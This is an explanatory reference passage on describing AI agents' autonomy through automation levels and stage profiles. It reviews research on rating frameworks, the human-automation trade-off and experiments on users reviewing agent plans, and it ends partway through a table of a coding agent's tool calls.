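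The bug-fixing agent could have two settings. In setting X, it reads files in the repository without asking and works out the cause, but the developer chooses the fix and makes it herself, so the profile is 2-2-0-0. In setting Y, the agent asks before opening each file, offers a diagnosis for her to confirm, and suggests a fix, which she again makes herself, so the profile is 1-1-1-0.

Adding up the levels puts X ahead of Y, 4 to 3. A manager who cares mostly about who makes the choices might instead count decision and action three times as heavily as the two earlier stages. With weights of 1, 1, 3 and 3, X still scores 4, but Y scores 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5. Y ranks higher whenever one step in decision selection counts for more than two steps at the earlier stages. Whether it should count for that much can't be determined from the profiles. A plain sum also depends on a choice of weights, since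 it gives every stage a weight of 1.

Pairs like X and Y are common, by this reference's own calculation. The 81 possible profiles make 3,240 pairs. Suppose that one profile outranks another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. At any one stage, there are nine ways to assign levels to two systems, and in six of them the second system is at least as high as the first. Over four stages that gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Subtracting the 81 in which the two profiles are identical leaves 1,215 pairs with a ranking, or 37.5%. Changing the weights of the stages cannot reverse the order of these pairs, but it can reverse the order of any of the other 2,025.

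More detailed scales make this worse. With ten levels at each stage, the share of pairs that can be ranked falls to about 18%, because two systems are less likely to tie at any one stage. The second system is at least as high as the first at a given stage in 55 of 100 cases, compared with six of nine on the working scale.

The postulate that later stages count as more allows considerably more pairs to be ranked. For example, it ranks 0-0-2-0 above 2-0-0-0, although neither is at least as high as the other at every stage. On a generous reading, a profile also ranks higher after two stages swap levels if the higher level ends up at the later stage. That reading ranks 2,226 of the 3,240 pairs (about 69%), but still not X and Y.

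These counts treat every profile as equally likely, and defenders of a single level can fairly object that nobody builds most of them. Designers who automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. Suppose a company's agents have only the profiles 1-0-0-0, 2-1-0-0, 2-2-1-0, 2-2-1-1 and 2-2-2-2. Each profile is at least as high as the previous one at every stage, so the company can number them from 1 to 5, and no choice of weights will change the order. Anyone with the list can turn a number back into its profile, so the company loses no information by using a single level.

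Laboratory research gives the objection some support. When Wickens and his colleagues ranked the systems compared in 18 experiments, they found no Case 4 pairs. However, experimenters choose conditions so that they can tell which has more automation, while companies choose agents for other reasons. The two developers with the same bug don't fit the pattern, because one gives the agent more freedom to read and diagnose while the other gives it more freedom to edit.

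So the company has to write out the profiles once to find out whether they fall into a single order. If they do, its staff can use the numbers and ignore the profiles until someone adds an agent that doesn't fit that order.

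## The cases for other dimensions and for dropping levels

A stage profile, like a single level, leaves out what an agent's work can affect. An agent that tidies a test folder and one that pays suppliers both have the profile 2-2-2-2 if neither asks anyone first.

Some researchers respond by keeping the profile but changing what it rates. Others think levels are the wrong tool and would rather describe how a person and a machine depend on each other, or just list which functions are switched on.

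### Autonomy as one dimension among four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew four dimensions from them, each running from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people.
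- Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into subgoals, put them in order and balance them against each other.
- Generality is how many kinds of task it can handle.

They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels for cars. The "principal" in it is whoever directs the agent, usually a person.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
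| A.1 | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all the others |
| A.2 | Performs a range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

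Efficacy is the dimension that would separate the two agents in the company. Its level comes from a grid:

| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it handles real objects itself, and nobody can simply reset the result.

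Once an agent can do more than observe, each step down the grid or to the right adds 1 to its score. A program with complete control of a simulated world therefore scores 3, the same as a robot with a few limited movements. The grid has the same problem as adding up stage levels, because somebody has to decide that one step of impact is worth one step of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a heuristic and say its weightings may need adjusting.

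One of the four systems they rate is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, equipped with tools such as browser control. They rate its autonomy A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Its efficacy is E.3, as it works mainly through people but can also affect things more directly by sending requests to other software. Its goal complexity is GC.4 because it can coordinate several objectives at once, and its generality is G.3 because it works across several fields.

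The efficacy rating is harder to apply than the others because its grid has no column for software that acts directly on real records, which is most of what a language-model agent does. The three existing columns cover simulations, actions taken through a human intermediary, and the movement of physical objects. An agent that deletes a customer database by sending a command fits none of them. A fourth column would fix this, though someone would have to decide where it belongs in the order.

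AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, shows why the extra dimensions are useful. It gets A.3 for autonomy, but only E.1 for efficacy and G.1 for generality, because it can affect only the outcome of a game. On the working scale, a program that reads the board, evaluates the position, chooses a move and plays it is at 2-2-2-2, the top of the scale, even though the worst it can do is lose a game.

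Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each dimension with a question for regulators. Autonomy affects how closely someone should monitor an agent, and efficacy affects how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want, because a long plan full of trade-offs is harder to compare with a good example than a summary is. Generality helps regulators decide whether to write rules for one industry or for all of them.

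Goal complexity and generality are less useful to someone setting up an agent, because they describe what the agent is capable of and stay the same when a developer turns approval prompts on or off.

### Rating an agent from its code

A profile of this kind is only useful if different people would give the same agent the same ratings. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this by reading the code that connects the language model to its tools and its user, without running the agent. Reading the code is cheaper than running tests and avoids the risk of the agent breaking something, but it can't reveal behaviour that appears only during use.

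They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated five attributes. Two concern an agent's impact and three concern people's oversight of it.

| | Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Impact | Actions | Only converses | Uses prepared tools | Runs any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | The internet and the host machine |
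| Oversight | Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a limit on their number | No set end |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Several of these ratings depend largely on one setting in the code. AutoGen's human input parameter has three possible values (always, only for termination, and never), which match the three levels in the table.

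Three researchers rated ten applications and then reached a consensus. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the host machine, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept logs or showed the user what was happening. Langflow, one of the ten, had the highest autonomy rating on the first four attributes and the lowest on observability. It therefore does a great deal alone but is relatively easy to watch, a combination that neither a single level nor a stage profile would show.

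Before reaching consensus, the raters agreed more on some attributes than on others. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 over all five attributes, which they describe as substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to rate because developers add their own tools and other frameworks on top of AutoGen, so the raters had no single place to find everything an agent could do.

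That is a poor result for the attribute that matters most to a manager worried about payments. It comes from ten applications, five of which the researchers picked for popularity and five for distinctiveness, and better instructions might well improve it. Still, what an agent can do was the hardest of the five questions to answer from code, although it sounds like the easiest.

### Where the person takes part

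These axes capture reach and consequence, which the four stages miss, but they don't show where in the work a person takes part.

In the example of the two developers with the same bug, one gives the agent more freedom to diagnose and the other gives it more freedom to edit. Both agents could reasonably be rated A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since each does much of the work and relies on its developer for something important. Their other three ratings would also match because the model, tools and repository are the same, so the agents would differ only in their stage profiles.

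Cihon and colleagues encounter this gap themselves. They compare an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools with one that needs approval after each mouse click, and ask which is more autonomous. They suspect that the answer depends on the kinds of action that need approval, which is roughly what a stage profile records. They also found applications in which one sub-agent always consulted a person while the others worked without her, so readers can infer little about what a person controls from her presence somewhere in the code.

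The obvious response is to describe both the stages and the reach. A note such as "2-2-1-1, can write to the test folder, no network access" does this in one line. OpenAI already separates the two in Codex, which has one setting for the sandbox and another for approvals. Replacing Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy level with four stage levels would be more thorough, but few people would learn to read the resulting profile of seven numbers. A plain statement of reach is probably better than a rating, because readers can understand "can pay suppliers" without learning a scale.

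### Why some airlines gave up their levels

The argument for dropping levels starts from the experience of airlines that tried to use them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report by a US working group on flight-deck automation. The group found that several airlines had policies defining levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and in flight, several airlines concluded that the definitions assumed a linear order that doesn't exist. They rewrote their policies so pilots could use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

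A cockpit's automatic features are hard to place on a single ladder because they are separate. Besides the flight management system, there is an autopilot that steers the aircraft, an autothrottle that sets engine power, and a flight director that shows the pilot where to steer. Suppose one pilot steers by hand, following the flight director, with the autothrottle on, while another uses the autopilot and sets the power by hand. Neither is clearly using more automation. If each of the four features is either on or off, there are 16 combinations, and a ladder of five levels can describe at most five of them.

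This counts heavily against a single hierarchy but less clearly against several, because someone could rate steering, power and navigation separately and describe every combination. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that researchers could use multiple hierarchies, divided by stage, by system function or in some other way.

The airlines' experience favours dividing automation by function rather than by stage. The autopilot and the autothrottle both carry out actions, so a stage profile for flying the aircraft would give them a single action level, which could not show which of them was on. To describe what the pilots were doing, the profile would have to cover a narrower job, such as steering. The same problem arises with a language-model agent that edits files freely but asks before using the network.

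The airlines stopped defining levels rather than replacing them with a better set, and relied on pilots to know the features. That can work for pilots who have trained on one type of aircraft and share a short vocabulary for its equipment. A manager with thirty agents from a dozen vendors has no such vocabulary, and a list of each vendor's settings would not let her compare the agents.

Jamieson and Skraaning's other example comes from oil and gas drilling. At a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, described two scales of automation levels, one of them Sheridan and Verplank's. His technical section had been reviewing the idea of levels for the previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found it useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the room, checked that he had understood,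 and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

This evidence is weaker than the airline report because it is a single workshop as recalled by a critic of levels. The engineers were also judging levels as a design aid, and they might have liked them better as a way to tell a rig crew what a machine does. Practitioners in other fields have adopted levels, some of them using tables of levels by stage, and Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that opinion is split.

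### Refining levels or discarding them

Kaber, whose 2018 article Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, saw many of the same problems and wanted to solve them with more detail. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his proposal that researchers should describe how people respond at various levels and use those descriptions to build detailed frameworks for designers. His example was to specify the car levels further. A researcher working on level 3, for instance, might record what drivers do when the car signals them to take over, and split the level if they behave differently on motorways and in towns.

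Jamieson and Skraaning think this leads away from what designers need, which is a general theory that would let them look up a level and predict how people will perform. Each extra hierarchy or finer step makes the description more accurate, but fewer systems fit it. If this continued, every system would have its own description, and designers could not apply what they learned from one system to another.

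The working scale allows 81 stage profiles, so if an agent does two jobs and needs a profile for each, there are 6,561 possible pairs (81 × 81). Nobody will build agents with most of these pairs, but a researcher studying how people perform with one particular pair may struggle to find a second agent that has it.

More detail also requires more data. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price's 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines relied on measurements of human performance that did not exist and probably never would. They think he has been right so far and can't see where the resources to prove him wrong would come from. Their own reactor-simulator research has added to their doubts that levels predict how well people perform complex work.

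Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber gave two reasons for keeping levels despite the inconsistent results: levels are handy, and researchers have nothing better to offer designers, who should not lose one tool before they have another. They reply that a tool that predicts badly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement does not justify a theory that doesn't fit the evidence. They suspect that the concepts are faulty and that finer versions will be too.

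They have the stronger argument about prediction. Kaber himself held that descriptions of levels matter little for design if nobody can connect them with how people perform. But a stage profile can also serve the more modest purpose of telling a colleague what an agent does before asking. A description that fits only one system can still serve that purpose. Drift is then a danger mostly because the list of categories can grow too long. If every agent needs its own categories, readers can't compare agents or remember what the categories mean.

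Kaber's second reason is also stronger for description than for design. An engineer without a good theory can build a prototype and test it in a realistic simulator, as Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to do, but someone who has to explain an agent's permissions to a new employee the same day needs some vocabulary for doing so.

Their most useful objection may be that levels leave some design questions out. While working on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that speaks for all of them. They also had to decide whether one crew member should talk to the automation privately or everyone should hear the conversation. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. A team that shares several language-model agents faces much the same choices, and a profile for each agent would not settle them.

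### Interdependence analysis

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that many approaches to human-machine cooperation, including adaptive automation, use levels of autonomy as the benchmark for deciding who does what. They prefer to start instead from interdependence, meaning the ways each party relies on the other or could benefit from its help.

Their method for finding these relationships, interdependence analysis, uses a table. A designer breaks the job into tasks and lists the capacities each one requires, such as seeing, deciding or lifting. She then considers different ways to arrange the team, with one party performing the task and the others possibly supporting it. She gives every party in each arrangement a colour.

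The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters. A performer is marked green if it can do the task, yellow if it can do it but not with perfect reliability, orange if it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. A supporter is marked green if its help would make the work more efficient, yellow if its help would make the work more reliable, orange if the performer can't do the task without that help, and red if it can't help.

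Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee mug from an office. One row of the table covers recognising the mug:

| Capacity needed | Robot performs | Person supports | Person performs | Robot supports |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Recognise a coffee mug | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Red |

In the first arrangement, the robot looks for the mug. It usually recognises one, so it is marked yellow. A person looking through its camera could correct some of its mistakes, so she is marked yellow too. In the second arrangement, the person finds the mug herself, and the example assumes that the robot can't improve on her eyesight.

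The two yellows mean that help is optional. The robot can fetch the mug alone, but it will bring back the wrong object less often if someone is available to help. If the load were too heavy for the robot, the row for lifting would show orange for the robot as performer and orange for the person as supporter, because the job would fail without her. Johnson and his co-workers call the relationship soft interdependence when help is optional and hard interdependence when it is required. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

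If the designer decides to support the optional help, she works out what it requires under three headings. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other, so the robot might send its camera picture with its best guess marked. Predictability means each can rely on what the other will do. For example, the robot might always pause before it picks up something it is unsure of. Directability means each can influence the other, so the person might be able to tell the robot to take the mug on the left.

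On the working scale, recognising the mug belongs to information analysis. The level is 2 if the robot relies on its own judgment and 1 if a person has to confirm it. A designer can't learn from the level why a person might be useful at that point, or that she will need the camera picture. The level also doesn't reflect help that nobody requested. For example, a developer watching an agent search for a bug might mention that one of the failing tests is out of date. This could save the agent an hour, but its level for analysis is still 2 because it didn't ask for help.

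The row is also incomplete, though, because it shows which arrangements are possible but not which one the designer built. An office worker can't tell from it whether this robot will pause and ask. Someone has to add that information, which will look a lot like a level.

The tables also get long. A job with twenty tasks, two capacities for each and the two arrangements above needs 40 rows and 160 coloured cells. That is reasonable for a team that will spend a year building a robot, but far too much for a buyer comparing thirty agents.

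### Control as a separate axis

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also rejects levels, along with the idea of computers as partners, which he attributes to Johnson and his co-workers. He sees computers as tools that should make people more capable. He objects that levels force a choice between human control and automation, since each step up Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives the computer more control and the person less. He says this leads designers to believe that more automation has to mean less human control.

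He draws automation and human control as separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano has high control and low automation, which is how people like it. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. He recommends high levels of both for most complex, poorly understood tasks. His examples of automation that gives people finer control include surgical robots, which let a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs while still performing the operation herself.

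Shneiderman extends the complaint to the four stages. He says they refine the discussion but still imply that full automation is the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which recommends that computers do no more than suggest an option when a decision is risky. However, some readers will take the top of an ordered scale as the target, whatever its inventors intended.

His main point applies more to a single level than to a profile. Many of his examples combine high automation with high control because the two apply to different parts of the job. A modern camera can focus by itself while the photographer chooses what to photograph. A profile can record this split, as in 2-2-0-0.

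The surgical robot is a problem for the stages because the surgeon and the machine contribute to the same movement at the same moment. The action is not level 0, because the machine is helping, and it is not level 2, because the machine does nothing without her. Level 1 doesn't fit either, because the machine isn't proposing anything for her to approve. Safety interlocks don't fit the scale either. Shneiderman mentions one that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. The scale covers only vetoes by people, so it has no level for a machine that can block a pilot's action.

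Unlike the stages, his axes run from low to high with no steps in between and no rule for measuring control. A developer who can stop an agent at any moment but never approves anything might count as having high or low control, so two people could place her on opposite sides of the diagram. A stage profile would at least rate the agent 2 for every stage it handles without asking.

A list of automation levels for each stage would not show whether the user knows how to stop the system. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic flight-control system that the user manual didn't describe. Boeing's designers believed that the system could not fail, and the pilots had no training in how to override it. Another aircraft could have the same system, with the same level at every stage, but a crew who had practised switching it off.

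## Whether the stages predict how people perform

A stage profile shows which parts of the work a machine has taken over, though not whether the crew has practised switching it off. Describing each stage separately is useful if people cope worse when a machine chooses for them than when it only informs them, because a single level wouldn't show that risk. If the stage makes no difference, the separate entries only make the description longer.

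### What eighteen experiments found

Wickens's trade-off model predicts that people perform better with automation while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers usually call this the lumberjack effect, after a comparison between automation and a tall tree in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021).

In 2014, Wickens and three colleagues tested the prediction with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The original papers rarely included the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people did. Conditions shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

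They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. This result doesn't contradict the predicted order, but the tie lowers tau to 0.82. The researchers then averaged the taus, weighting every experiment equally.

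| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | People do better |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | People do worse |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | Work feels lighter |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | People know less about what is going on |

The most consistent result is that more automation improves performance while the automation works. One of the 16 experiments found the opposite, and three found no relationship. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose sharply in two, and the average effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

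Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. An aid that makes people half a second slower to recover can get the same −1 as one that makes them crash. A small experiment that misses a real difference goes into the average as a tie.

A more basic problem for stage profiles is that degree of automation combines level and stage, so these averages could look much the same if only the amount of automation mattered. A company that gives each agent a single level could cite the same averages to support that practice.

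### The step from analysis to decision

The evidence specifically about stages comes from a further analysis of six of the 18 experiments, in which some conditions only helped people find out what was happening and others also helped them choose or carry out a response. The average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the automation takes over some of the choosing. They advised designers who are seriously worried about recovery from failures to keep people involved in both decisions and actions.

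The −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments. The meta-analysis's table of results gives values for performance after a failure only for those two, −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.91. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The +0.68 is based on all six experiments, although their values in the table average 0.74.

The researchers also found this boundary by looking for features that the experiments with the strongest trade-offs had in common. They considered people's training and expertise, the number of tasks people had to handle at once and the design of the displays, and the step from analysis to decision stood out. A pattern found this way may be real, but someone has to test it on experiments other than the ones that suggested it.

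The other seven experiments with a failure measure average only −0.17, so most of the harm may come from crossing the boundary between analysis and decision rather than from adding automation on either side of it. That would justify giving a system at least two entries, one for finding out what is going on and one for responding, much like the two-part version Wickens uses in his talks. It would not justify four entries, because the analysis did not compare information acquisition with information analysis, or decision with action.

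Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on icing illustrates the boundary. Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the pilot may have little time to respond. They tested two kinds of aid with commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator. A status display shows the pilot information about the ice and leaves the response to her, while a command display shows her what to do. If both displays detect and assess the ice by themselves, their profiles on the working scale are 2-2-0-0 and 2-2-1-0, which differ only in the decision entry.

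The experiment supported the trade-off, since more automation helped while the aid worked and hurt when it failed. This is probably because a pilot given a mistaken status report still has to think about how to respond, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the report implies, while a pilot who follows a mistaken command skips that step. However, the meta-analysis includes this experiment only in its measure of performance while the aid works. Its measure of performance after a failure covers people who have to do the task by hand because the automation has stopped altogether, not people who receive bad advice.

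### Licensed operators in a reactor simulator

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four that used other people and found little sign of the trade-off. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did benefit from more automation while it worked. But the meta-analysis reports zero effects throughout for an experiment with air-traffic controllers, and neither of two drone experiments with military personnel showed a benefit. One drone experiment had only six participants and the other had three in each condition, so they are only weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't apply to experts.

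Jamieson and Skraaning then analysed a larger experiment from 2002, in which eight crews of licensed operators worked in a simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, one manual and three with increasing support from software that guided the crew through its operating procedures.

Each session began with about half an hour of testing the plant's pressure relief system, during which one relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to compensate by shutting a second valve, the block valve. A new disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The faulty valve and the disturbance varied between sessions.

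*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, which contradicts the lumberjack effect.

The operators' own opinions were less favourable. They reported more trouble cooperating with the automation and staying in the loop as its degree rose. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides for a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives effect sizes of 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for staying in the loop. These are roughly the shares of the remaining variation that the degree of automation accounts for. The slides give 0.30 for situation awareness, but that is for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. Calculated in the same way as the other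 two, the effect size is about 0.11, so the operators' complaints were a stronger result than the gain in awareness.

### The argument over the reactor study

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors*. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they welcomed an experiment with real operators but argued that it had not tested their prediction.

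One disagreement is about what failed. Wickens and colleagues point out that a valve broke while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support itself, such as software that suggests a wrong step. Software that helps people manage faults might well help them more when it does more. Jamieson and Skraaning counter that the crew lost the software's help too, because the software could not continue to the next step until the stuck valve had closed. A later critic who agreed with Wickens on most points accepted that failures like this are typical of real ones.

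Wickens and colleagues also dispute how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored their answers against those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the ratings because the usual method, freezing the simulator to ask questions, interrupts the crew's work. That is a reasonable motive, but the objection still stands, because a crew that has to recover needs to know the valve's position at the time, and a questionnaire at the end can't show whether it did.

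Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original test might have been somewhat weak, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely in this simulator, but it is only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

The experiment did not measure performance while everything was working, so it could show whether more automation hurt crews after a failure, but not whether it had helped them beforehand. Testing a trade-off requires measuring both. Jamieson and Skraaning described the four versions of the software using the four stages, but analysed them as a single scale of increasing automation. Like the averages in the meta-analysis, their result is about the amount of automation and does not show whether the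 stage matters.

Wickens and colleagues thought that the operators' complaints deserved more weight, since the questions came closest to what the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning are more cautious, noting that people may complain about automation because it is new to them or they dislike it. But the complaints are hard to dismiss entirely, because an experienced operator may notice that she is losing track of the plant before it affects her performance in a test.

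Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and the debate resumed in 2024 in a journal issue about what counts as an automation failure. One objection was that crews who had already dealt with one stuck valve would expect the next. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that many crews still found the solution late or not at all, and that they had randomised the order of the conditions. Another objection was that people following a procedure with no competing tasks have little reason to lose track. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had to deal with several developing problems at once.

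Other research on nuclear procedures is inconclusive. In an earlier simulator experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their slides, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, with no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, working alone. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures and found better performance and lower workload at high levels of automation, but worse situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Hall (2023) found only partial support for the predictions in a study of computer-based procedures. Some of the benefits appeared when the procedure displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls, which is consistent with the idea that help with information and help with action have different effects.

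Both sides agree that researchers need more experiments with experienced people and realistic failures, but they disagree about how much to expect from the existing ones. Wickens and colleagues call the application to complex work "an open issue", while Jamieson and Skraaning warn designers not to rely on it. The warning seems right about forecasts, because nobody can tell from a profile of 2-2-2-2 how much slower a trained crew will be to recover. But the evidence that more automation makes failures harder to handle is good enough that a designer who hands decisions to a machine should check how people cope when it goes wrong.

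### A problem with measuring levels

Jamieson and Skraaning had another reason for their doubts, one that affects any test of the stages in realistic work. In a 1998 experiment, specialists designed six reactor scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm these classifications from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done.

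Several formulas for calculating a scenario's level disagreed with one another, and none reproduced the specialists' classification. Some counted how often the devices acted, some added up how long the devices were active, and some subtracted the work that operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, a scenario could have received almost any level.

The same thing would happen to someone who rated a coding agent by the share of work it did. An agent that runs 200 quick searches while a developer makes one difficult decision is highly automated by number of actions, but perhaps not by importance. The working scale avoids this problem because it records whether the agent has to ask before acting, which a person can look up in the settings. The drawback is that two agents with the same profile may leave people very different amounts of work, which makes it harder to predict performance from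 the profile.

### User involvement in an agent's plan and its execution

People who use language-model agents often review the agent's work rather than take it over, so this kind of use needs separate experiments. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 participants. The agent helped them with six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out by calling tools.

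The experiment is unusually relevant to a stage profile because the researchers separately varied whether users took part in planning and in execution. On the working scale, involving the user in planning lowers the decision entry from 2 to 1, and involving her in execution lowers the action entry from 2 to 1.

User involvement improved task results when users could repair an imperfect plan or correct an error as the agent carried it out. Suppose an agent is paying a bill and its plan doesn't include verifying the amount due. A user who reviews the plan can add that step. If the plan is sound but the agent is about to pay from the wrong account, the user is more likely to notice when it asks her to approve the payment. A single "needs approval" level would cover both plan review and payment approval, even though they catch different mistakes.

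Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks users made the plan worse. A company that lowers both entries to 1 for every task may therefore tire its users and introduce a few new errors. He and colleagues recommend adjusting the user's involvement to the task and the person.

Taking part did not teach users when to trust the agent. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled them into trusting wrong results. That would weaken the case for plan review as a safeguard, because language models are very good at making plans sound plausible. The same concern applies to Claude Code, whose users reject far more plans than permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

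### From taking over to reviewing

The results of the operator experiments apply only partly to agents. After an automation failure, a controller or a reactor crew has to act while the situation keeps changing. A developer whose coding agent stops halfway through a bug fix can usually wait before taking over, and she can see in the change history what the agent did. If the agent rewrote forty files, she may need an afternoon to understand them, but the delay is unlikely to hurt anyone.

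Some agents do work under time pressure. An agent restarting a company's servers or moving customer records between databases can leave a half-finished job that quickly gets worse. The findings on recovery are more relevant in these cases, because whoever takes over is in much the same position as the reactor crew.

Perhaps more often, an agent finishes its work but makes an error that is easy to miss. The closest equivalent in the operator research is a person who follows incorrect advice without noticing. The meta-analysis counted such errors under situation awareness, alongside direct tests of what people knew. Its −0.29 for situation awareness may therefore be a better guide for reviewers than the −0.34 for taking over. However, it is one of the less certain results, with two experiments finding an effect in the opposite direction.

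Expertise also makes the comparison harder. The users in He and colleagues' experiment were doing everyday tasks, whereas a developer may know her repository as well as an operator knows a plant, which could help her spot a bad fix. But she may use several agents that change every few weeks, while a plant crew trains together on one control room.

The boundary between analysis and decision is the hardest finding to apply. In the operator experiments, people on the safer side of it chose the response themselves, which is level 0 for decisions on the working scale. Most people who use agents no longer work at that level. Claude Code is at level 1 for decisions in plan mode and at level 2 with fewer restrictions. Both settings are past the boundary, so the −0.90 would be of little use in comparing them even if it came from more than two experiments.

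The researchers explain the boundary by the generation effect. This gives some reason to doubt that approving a plan restores the benefit, since the person who approves it did not come up with it. The developer could instead decide on the fix herself and let the agent make the edits and run the tests, a profile of 2-2-0-2. If the explanation is right, she should be better prepared to notice a bad result than a colleague who approves the agent's plan. He and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because the agent always wrote the first plan.

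## Whether the four stages fit a language-model agent

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens note that their four stages overlap and call the division almost certainly a gross simplification of how people process information. They add that cycles of perceiving and acting may describe the work better than a fixed sequence. A rough fit may be good enough for a radar display, which does one kind of work all day. The overlaps matter more for a language-model agent, which can switch between reading, testing and editing within a minute.

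### Ten tool calls

Suppose a developer looks after the code of an online shop, which sometimes charges customers with a discount code one cent too much. She asks a coding agent to fix this, and the agent makes ten tool calls:

| | Tool call | Stage |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Lists the project's files | Acquisition |
| 2 | Searches them for the word "discount" | Acquisition |
| 3 | Opens the file that calculates prices | Acquisition |
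| 4 | Runs the existing tests | Acquisition or action |
| 5 | Fetches a web page about the rounding function | Acquisition or action |
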